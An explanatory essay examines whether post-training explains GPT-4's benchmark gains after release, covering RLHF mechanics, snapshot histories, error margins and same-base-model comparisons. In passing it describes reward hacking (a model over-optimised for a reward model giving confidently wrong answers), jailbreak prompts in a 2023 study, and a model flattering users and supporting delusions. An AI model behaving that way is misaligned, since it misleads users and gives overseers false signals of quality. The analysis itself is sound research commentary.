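# Post-training as a source of capability gains in released models such as GPT-4

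## Post-training and the claim that GPT-4 improved after release

OpenAI released the large language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Over roughly the next year, it released newer models under the same name or a close variant, and these scored higher than the original on tests of mathematics, science and coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its post-training team, said in a May 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that most of one such improvement came from post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its first and usually largest stage of training. A month later, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) cited the same improvement in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the coming decade of AI, as evidence that progress would be fast.

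The first stage is pre-training. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. During pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The developer repeats this over a body of text that is usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026).

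Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gives the example of the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which researchers made by post-training that base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

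Post-training is all the training a developer does on a base model after pretraining. Schulman told Patel that a base model can imitate almost any kind of writer, and that post-training narrows it to one persona, an assistant whose answers people like and find useful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 was pretrained and then post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It does not disclose the model's size, data, training compute or the details of the training method.

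The GPT-4 Technical Report compared the base model with the post-trained model. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. Post-training did bring a large gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Fourteen months later, Schulman gave post-training most of the credit for GPT-4's improvement since release, although it had at first made little difference to the model's multiple-choice exam results.

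### The versions of GPT-4

OpenAI sells access to its models through a programming interface (API), where each model has a general name and one or more snapshots, which are dated versions that stay fixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page, snapshots are meant to keep performance and behaviour consistent for customers who request them by their full names. OpenAI can switch the general name to a different snapshot. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that in June 2023 the company switched "gpt-4" to a new snapshot, gpt-4-0613, and customers who wanted the March model had to request gpt-4-0314. The company added that most of its measurements had improved but that the new version might do worse on some tasks.

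The release dates of the later models come from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The table stops at GPT-4o, but the changelog also lists GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

| Released | Snapshot | Product name |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 |
| 13 June 2023 | gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4 |
| 6 November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) |
| 25 January 2024 | gpt-4-0125-preview | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) |
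| 9 April 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 13 May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | GPT-4o |
| 6 August 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | GPT-4o |
| 20 November 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | GPT-4o |

The June 2023 model added function calling, the ability to produce a correctly formatted request to an outside program. GPT-4 Turbo was a bigger change. OpenAI introduced it as the "next generation" of GPT-4, cut the price of input text to a third, and let customers submit the equivalent of more than 300 pages at once. Its knowledge of events ran to April 2023, while nearly all of the original model's pre-training data stopped at September 2021. *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (The Decoder, 2024) gives December 2023 as the cutoff for the April 2024 version. Newer knowledge requires training on newer text, so the base model may have changed as well.

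The early snapshots are now hard to re-examine, so comparisons have to rely mostly on scores recorded while the models were running. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown date as 26 March 2026 for gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0125-preview, and 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-0613, the April 2024 Turbo model and the first GPT-4o.

### One round of post-training, step by step

OpenAI has not published its post-training method for GPT-4, but it did publish an earlier one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which came out a year before GPT-4, describes how the company turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. This three-stage method was the standard approach for several years.

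The question "What is the sum of all the multiples of 7 below 100?" can show what each stage does. The answer is 735, the sum of the fourteen multiples from 7 to 98. (The scores and success rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.) A base model may well respond with 735. It may just as well respond with another question, such as the sum of the multiples of 9 below 100, because questions like this often appear in lists of exercises, where another exercise is a likely continuation.

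In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to predict those answers token by token. This is the same method as pre-training, applied to different text. Afterwards the model tries to solve the question. It counts the multiples, takes out the factor 7, adds the numbers from 1 to 14 to get 105, and multiplies by 7. Suppose it gets 735 in four attempts out of ten, and in the other six it counts 15 multiples instead of 14 and gets 840.

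**Comparisons and the reward model.** The developer now samples two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. Many such choices go into training a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI built it from the fine-tuned model by removing the last layer and training it to output a score. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is in Lambert's notation

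$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x, y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into an estimated probability that a person would pick $y_w$. If the preferred answer, 735, scores 2.0 and the rejected answer, 840, scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70, and training would adjust the parameters to reduce it. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This step trains only the reward model, so the model that answers questions still succeeds four times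 in ten.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage the model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization, which Schulman and colleagues had devised in 2017. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

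The symbol $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a dataset and the answers that $\pi$ writes to them, so the first term is the average reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model differs from that copy. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

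In the example, the average reward starts at 1.10, because four in ten answers earn 2.0 and the other six earn 0.5. With $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, a model that produced 735 every time would have an average reward of 2.0 but a penalty of 0.92, for a total of 1.08, slightly below the starting value. The highest total, 1.37, comes when about three in four answers are correct. The model could already find the right method some of the time, but its score on questions of this type in a mathematics test would rise from 40% to 75%.

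The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on a limited number of comparisons, and a model optimized too strongly for its score will produce answers that score well for bad reasons. For example, if the people comparing answers tended to pick the more confident one without checking the count, an answer that confidently gave 840 would earn a high reward. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which increases both the benefit of a good reward model and the harm from a poor one.

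### Why a later round can beat the first

A developer can repeat this procedure. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes an early example with DeepMind's model Gopher. In each round, people rated answers from the best models so far, and the researchers added the ratings to the training set and trained new models on all of it. They did four rounds for short factual answers and two more for longer ones.

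The second round of post-training starts with a model that gives better answers. Reinforcement learning samples answers and strengthens the good ones, so it can teach a model little from a question the model never gets right. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that developers first use imitation to bring the model close to correct solutions, because it has to produce one before it can learn from it. After one round, the model occasionally gets some harder questions right, and the next round can strengthen those answers. The comparisons improve too. Once the wrong answer 840 has become rare, people can spend their time choosing between two correct solutions, or between a solution with a small mistake and a sound one. The base model can stay the same throughout.

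Schulman told Patel that he thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to reproduce ChatGPT from its underlying model. Even excellent human answers, he said, are hard for a model to fit. He would have wanted several rounds and, without reinforcement learning, would have had people edit the model's own answers.

In the same interview, Schulman said that his team worked on the quality and quantity of its data, more frequently repeated the cycle of deploying a model and collecting new data from its use, and changed the kind of annotation it asked people for. He did not say how much each had contributed, only that many such changes add up. In the multiples of 7 example, better quality could mean annotators who check the count, and a different kind of annotation could mean marking the line where a solution goes wrong instead of choosing between two whole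 answers. The amount of data need not be large. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and Schulman recalled that around 30 examples were enough to teach the model that it could not do such things, including things the examples did not mention.

Post-training is also quick to repeat. Dubois says one iteration takes from months for the early stages of training to days for the last ones, which helps explain how a company can offer a better model every few months without pre-training a new one each time.

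Since then the source of the reward has changed. For a question like the one about the multiples of 7, a program can replace the reward model by comparing the final number with 735 and returning 1 or 0. A confident answer of 840 might persuade a hurried annotator, but it would fail this check. For code, the program can run the tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert describes a general shift towards it, with far more compute going into every stage of post-training. In Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview from the end of 2025, Josh McGrath of OpenAI treats the old and new methods as the same family of algorithms and says they differ in the data and in how far the signal can be trusted.

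OpenAI's first models of this type, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, four months after Schulman's remark. Dubois says that by 2026 the company had moved on to applying the same tools to ordinary work, where there is no answer key.

### What Schulman and Aschenbrenner said

The hundred-point figure came from the interviewer, Patel, who said that the current GPT-4's Elo score was about a hundred points above the original's and asked whether post-training accounted for all of it. "Yeah, most of that is post-training," Schulman answered. He then listed ways to improve post-training and said that together they amounted to a good increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods. Neither named a specific GPT-4 snapshot, and Schulman did not say what accounted for the rest of the gain.

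The score comes from a public leaderboard then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated $d$ points above another should win a share $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$ of their contests, which is 64% for a 100-point lead. This is the same logistic function as in the reward model, on a different scale.

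Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, treated the improvement as part of a broader account of AI progress. He divided that progress into more computing power, more efficient algorithms for making base models, and "unhobbling", his term for algorithmic improvements that bring out abilities a base model already has, often at a fraction of the cost of pre-training. He considered unhobbling the hardest of the three to quantify.

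His list of unhobblings has six entries. The first is RLHF, for which he cites OpenAI's finding that human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as one more than a hundred times larger without it. The second is chain of thought, which lets a model work through a problem in writing before it answers. He estimates this is worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning. The third is scaffolding, software that makes a model plan, propose and criticise in separate steps. The next two are tools, such as a web browser, and longer context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

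The last entry is "posttraining improvements", with GPT-4 as the example. Aschenbrenner reported that the current version scored 72% on MATH, which uses high-school competition problems, up from about 50%. It scored about 50% on GPQA, which uses graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, up from about 40%. It had also gained nearly 100 points on the Arena, roughly the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, two Anthropic models that differed about fiftyfold in price.

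Aschenbrenner relied on Schulman in attributing the improvement to post-training, which he wrote had "unlocked latent model capability". The word "latent" is Aschenbrenner's interpretation. When an interviewer asked Dubois whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out existing ones, Dubois said the question was difficult to answer scientifically. Patel had asked Schulman only about the Arena rating, but Aschenbrenner applied the answer to MATH and GPQA as well.

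## What the scores of successive GPT-4 versions show

The most uniform record of the later GPT-4 versions is the results table in *simple-evals*, a small test program that OpenAI published to be open about its accuracy figures. OpenAI gave each snapshot below the same short system message and a plain instruction without worked examples, and let it reason in writing before answering. The table doesn't include the original GPT-4. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. All scores are percentages.

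| Snapshot | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview (Turbo, November 2023) | 64.3 | 42.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview (Turbo, January 2024) | 64.5 | 41.4 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 73.4 | 49.3 | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 76.6 | 49.9 | 91.0 | 87.2 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 75.9 | 53.1 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 90.2 | 85.7 |

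The first two GPT-4 Turbo versions scored about the same on MATH. The April 2024 version then scored 8.9 points higher on MATH and 7.9 points higher on GPQA than the version before it.

Some of any such difference is luck, because a test contains only a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. If two versions score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

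$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. OpenAI's table does not state how many questions each model answered. The full MATH test set has 5,000, which would give a margin of 1.8 points between January and April. With only 500 questions it would be 5.7, and the rise of 8.9 exceeds that too. GPQA is much smaller. On its main set of 448 questions the margin is 6.5 points, and on the harder "Diamond" subset of 198 it is 9.8, so the 7.9-point rise passes the first and fails the second. HumanEval has 164 problems and a margin of about 7.5, so the rise from 83.7 to 88.2 could be chance.

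This calculation overstates the uncertainty because it treats the versions as if they had answered different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work showing that a question-by-question comparison can be several times more powerful. Suppose a new version gets a net 16 more of the 198 Diamond questions right, an improvement of 8 points. The improvement is clear if the version gained 26 questions and lost 10, which gives a margin of error of 5.8 points, but doubtful if it gained 46 and lost 30, which raises the margin to 8.6. OpenAI's table gives only total scores, so it can't be used for this comparison.

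Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs many benchmarks itself, reports similar results. Its *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* lists a GPQA Diamond score of 47% for the April version, up from 42% for the January version. On the hardest level of MATH, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

### The missing starting point

Aschenbrenner's essay quotes a MATH score of 72% for the newer GPT-4 model. Its notes give two scores for the original, 42.5% from before the release and 52.9% from early 2023, which come from different test set-ups. The gain since March 2023 is about 30 points from the lower score and 19 from the higher one. The 10.4-point difference between the two starting scores is larger than the whole rise from January to April 2024.

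The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 86.7% on MMLU in OpenAI's table and 81% on Epoch's page. Differences of this size between test set-ups are common. OpenAI warns in the notes to its table that results are sensitive to prompting, and that some testers still use worked examples or role-play instructions designed for base models.

If the older MATH scores are compared with those in OpenAI's table, more than half of the gain by April 2024 came between the original GPT-4 and the first Turbo version in November 2023. Starting from 52.9%, the score rose 20.5 points, 11.4 of them by the first Turbo. Starting from 42.5%, it rose 30.9 points, 21.8 of them by the first Turbo. However, OpenAI's table has no like-for-like comparison between the original GPT-4 and the first Turbo.

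GPQA has a better baseline. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists the original model's score on the Diamond questions as 36%, 11 points below that of the April 2024 Turbo. The gap is close to the ten-point rise Aschenbrenner reported and slightly larger than the 9.6-point margin of error for comparing two scores on 198 questions.

### Whether Turbo had a new base model

Aschenbrenner's 72% on MATH for the "current" GPT-4 matches only the April 2024 Turbo, since the January 2024 Turbo scored well below that and GPT-4o well above. METR, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on their own, left Turbo out of a study of post-training because it was "likely based on a different base model", in which case any difference in performance could have come partly from pre-training. METR was guessing, though it was better placed to do so than most outsiders because it had access to the GPT-4 base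 model and received computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI's public descriptions do not settle the question. Turbo's more recent knowledge could have come from further pre-training of the existing base model. Its lower price suggests that it is cheaper to run, but a cheaper model could be better or worse before post-training. In a table from mid-2026, Epoch AI lists the same estimated training compute for the March and June 2023 versions, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and "Unknown" for the April 2024 Turbo.

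Schulman's statement that "most" of the Arena gain came from post-training could be true even if Turbo had a new base model, provided that model was about as capable as the old one. But Aschenbrenner's conclusion that post-training released abilities already latent in GPT-4 depends on the base model being the same, and nobody outside OpenAI has established that for Turbo.

### An independent index

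Few benchmarks cover every version from March 2023 onwards under the same conditions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works around this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and using models that took several of them to work out how hard each one is. The approach, which Epoch developed with researchers at Google DeepMind, first appeared in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

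$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, or ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model four points above the difficulty should score 70% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, and 58% on one with a slope of 0.08, such as the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

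The table shows three sets of estimates for the same older models. The September values are from Epoch AI's data on the index's long-term trend, and the latest are from its pages on the individual models, including *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)*. The ranges in brackets are Epoch's uncertainty intervals.

| Version | Mid-2026 | September 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 122 |
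| GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.7 (118.4–125.2) | 121.9 (116.0–124.2) | 120 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 (124.9–131.5) | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 126 |

In the first two sets, the April 2024 Turbo is less than two points ahead of the original, and the intervals overlap heavily. The two models could have been equally capable on those estimates, though the overlap does not show that they were. Part of the uncertainty is about the difficulty of benchmarks used to test both models. An error there would move both estimates in the same direction, so the interval for the difference could be narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

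In the latest estimates the gap is about four points, mainly because the estimate for the March 2023 model has dropped from 126 to 122, although the model itself hasn't changed since 2023. According to Epoch AI's notes on the index, it fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new data on other models can shift an old model's value. Old models are especially affected because they have so few scores. Epoch requires at least four between 10% and 90%, after adjustment. Its page for the March 2023 version shows only seven results, including 95% on HellaSwag, 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. Scores so close to the top or bottom of a test are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Developers also reported some of the older scores themselves.

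The index fits the view that GPT-4's scores did not rise steadily. In all three sets, the June 2023 version scored below the one it replaced.

### The 2023 dispute over decline

In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June snapshots to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The average answer shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four because the June version left out the steps and replied only "No".

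Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. The March version listed possible divisors and then stated that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

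Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and accuracy became 84.0% for the March version and 51.1% for the June version. If the results on primes stayed the same, the June version got nearly every composite right and nearly every prime wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor had described. On the same assumption, the March version got about 70% of composites right, far more than if it had guessed "prime" every time. This is probably because Chen and colleagues did not exclude numbers with small factors. Most composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, as even careless working would show. The March version could recognise easy composites when it wrote out some steps, but the June version had stopped writing them.

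Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, while fine-tuning changes its behaviour, or which capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt. A drop in score after an update therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability, and by the same reasoning, a rise after post-training doesn't prove that it has gained one. Aschenbrenner's view of post-training was similar, although he used it to argue for optimism about progress.

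The coding results in the same study depended heavily on how answers were graded. The share of answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code even when told to give only the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March one, roughly 70% against 50%. The June version also answered fewer harmful questions wrapped in a well-known jailbreak prompt, 31% against 78%.

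A newer case involves a general model name instead of a dated snapshot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with those recorded in August by an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench. They used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, manic ideas and pseudoscience, and another model played the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded both sets of results. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushback. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the change.

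### When votes and test scores disagree

The 100-point Arena lead that Schulman was asked about reflects a real preference, but the older model would still win about 36 contests in 100. Post-training should also improve Arena scores more than scores on other measures, because RLHF trains a model on people's choices between two answers, and the Arena ranks models by the same kind of choice.

GPT-4o shows how much such votes can differ from other test results. According to the blogger Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, the November 2024 version had an Arena rating of 1360, against 1285 for the first version in May. By the Elo formula, a 75-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 61%. Over the same six months, its MATH score in OpenAI's own table fell from 76.6 to 68.5, which is well outside the margin of error. Its GPQA score also fell, from 49.9 to 46.0, but that drop is not clearly outside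 the margin.

The Arena also calculates ratings that correct for style, such as answer length and the use of headings and lists. Coagulopath reports that this correction lowered the November version's rating by about 50 points. If the correction left the May version's rating unchanged, the November version's lead would shrink to about 25 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

Coagulopath concluded that OpenAI had optimised the model for human preference at the expense of its abilities, and may have made it smaller, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker than this implies. The scores he quotes fell only slightly, from 54.0 to 52.8 on LiveBench, a mixed benchmark, and from 72.9% to 71.4% on a coding test run by Aider. Epoch's September 2026 estimates put the May version at 128.8 and the November version at 129.4. It is safer to conclude that people came to prefer GPT-4o's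 answers while its ability on most tests stayed about the same and its MATH score dropped.

### Contamination and practice for the test

A score can also rise because the test questions were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. MATH has been public since 2021, and OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-4 Technical Report that it had mixed problems from the benchmark's training set, which are separate from the test questions, into GPT-4's pre-training data. GPQA appeared in November 2023, after the first Turbo's knowledge cutoff of April 2023 but before the April 2024 version's cutoff of December 2023. The later model's training data could therefore have included GPQA questions, while the earlier model's could not, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

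One way to check for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models, including GPT-4, showed little sign of a drop. This makes wholesale memorisation a less likely explanation for GPT-4's arithmetic scores, but the study did not cover MATH or GPQA.

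A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that much of newer open models' advantage over older ones disappeared when both were given the same extra training on test-like material. Post-training offers many opportunities for this kind of practice, since it teaches a model how to set out a solution and state a final answer. Epoch acknowledges that its index, the ECI, will overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks.

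## Updates in which the base model stayed the same

If two models share a base model, any difference in their scores on a fair test comes from post-training. Such comparisons avoid the main doubt about GPT-4 Turbo, which is that its gains may have come from pre-training, since OpenAI never described its base model.

Comparisons between models that share a base model can still mix up two different gains. One comes from turning the base model into the first released version, which every developer does. The other comes from later replacing that version with a better one, which is the gain Schulman and Aschenbrenner were talking about. A comparison between the base model and a later snapshot includes both.

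### METR's agent tasks

In March 2024, METR compared the GPT-4 base model with the March and June 2023 snapshots, treating all three as products of the same pre-training. It tested them as agents on 195 tasks in 12 families. Some tasks were practical, such as building a small web service or repairing a faulty server, but question answering and reasoning tasks made up 61% of the weighting. These included 50 GPQA questions, for which the agent could search the web.

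A simple scaffold gave the model a short prompt explaining the situation, ran each action the model wrote as a Bash or Python command, and returned the result. METR gave each task a budget of 500,000 tokens, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. For the base model, METR added a demonstration of agent behaviour to the prompt.

The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30±6%. METR got a similar improvement by switching its most elaborate agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

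METR then kept the June model and improved the agent around it. It switched to OpenAI's function-calling format and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the agent write eight possible actions at every step and take the one scored highest by a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings. Success reached 38±6%, which was not a statistically significant rise.

Only the gain from March to June 2023 came after release. METR shows the March score in a chart but doesn't state it in the text. Aschenbrenner read it as 20%, which would mean that about 15 of the 25 points were gained before release and 10 after.

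If both scores have a margin of error of six points, the margin on their difference is about 8.5 points, which the ten-point rise only just exceeds. METR's own eight-point improvement falls slightly short of that margin, but the two gains are so close that it would be odd to treat one as real and the other as noise. All the agents faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could give a clearer answer.

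OpenAI had added function calling in June, and training a model to write correctly formatted requests may also have helped it write METR's text commands. The same update lowered GPT-4's estimated ECI and its accuracy in Chen and colleagues' prime-number test, so whether the model improved depended on the task.

METR lists several reasons why its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would distinguish between these agents, and for some task families it first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task. More seriously, it spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. A better prompt would probably have raised the base model's 5% and reduced the gain from post-training, though it wouldn't have affected the difference between March and June.

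Other limitations may have made the measured gains smaller than they could have been. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, which allowed supervised training but not reinforcement learning. METR also did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

### Why exam scores hardly moved

OpenAI had compared the base and post-trained models itself a year earlier, and got a very different result. Across 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed considerably, and 13 rose while 15 fell. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this variation is chance. The AMC 12, a mathematics contest, has 25 questions, so the rise from 20% to 32% amounts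 to three more correct answers.

The way OpenAI asked the questions explains much of the difference from METR's study. Its prompt resembled an answer key. Several solved problems, each with an explanation and the letter of the answer, came before a new problem and the start of its explanation. The natural continuation was to finish the explanation and give an answer, so the prompt supplied the format that the model would otherwise have had to learn in post-training.

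OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for free-response questions. It considered a fair comparison difficult because its method of collecting answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

An agent also has to do many things correctly in a row. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 74% of the time will finish about 5% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 89% of the time will finish about 31%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore produce a jump as large as the one METR reported. The example exaggerates the effect, since real agents can sometimes notice an error and try again, but small mistakes don't compound in a comparable way on a multiple-choice exam.

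The two results are compatible. GPT-4's base model already had most of the ability it needed for exams, and post-training made it far more usable for long tasks. OpenAI's exam comparison covers only the post-training done before release, so later rounds may have improved exam scores too.

### Open-weight updates

Outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what changed in a closed model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 was in post-training, a claim much like Schulman's. Lambert quotes him in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*.

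Anyone can download both versions of an open-weight model and run them under the same conditions. DeepSeek said its March 2025 update of V3 kept the same base model and improved only the post-training. It reported that the model's score rose from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA, and from 39.6 to 59.4 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. Meta likewise credited better post-training for the gains of Llama 3.3 70B over Llama 3.1 70B, which included a rise from 68.0 to 77.0 on MATH. Meta didn't publish a separate base model for the newer version, so this case is slightly weaker evidence.

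Lambert gives an example from his own work on OLMoE, a small open model. A second version of its post-training raised the average score on his team's tests from 35 to 48. He says this left "the majority of pretraining" untouched. However, he counts the last, high-quality part of pre-training among the techniques a team can change between versions, so under a stricter definition OLMoE's base model may have changed a little.

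RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which the company started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model Alibaba had already released publicly, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. RadixArk used only 1,200 long agent tasks and trained for 18 days on 144 H200 chips, or about 62,000 chip-hours.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
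| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| IFBench | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 90.7 |

The score more than doubled on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of long command-line tasks similar to what RadixArk trained on. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. The rise on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. RadixArk chose which tests to publish, but its results resemble METR's, with large gains on long tasks and small ones on exam questions.

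Together, these cases show that a developer can keep the same base model and still raise a released model's scores by as much as GPT-4's rose on MATH or GPQA between January and April 2024. This makes Schulman's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's improvement happened the same way.

### How much prompting can recover

METR's admission about the base-model prompt raises a wider problem. If a base model fails a test because of how it presents its answers, a better prompt might recover some of the score without any training.

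*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this for four small open models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The benchmark was built to test whether AI agents can do post-training themselves, but its baselines include each base model and the version its maker post-trained. The researchers tested each base model twice, once in a chat format and once with worked examples and no chat format. The scores are averages over the four models.

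| Test | Base, chat format | Base, worked examples | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 |

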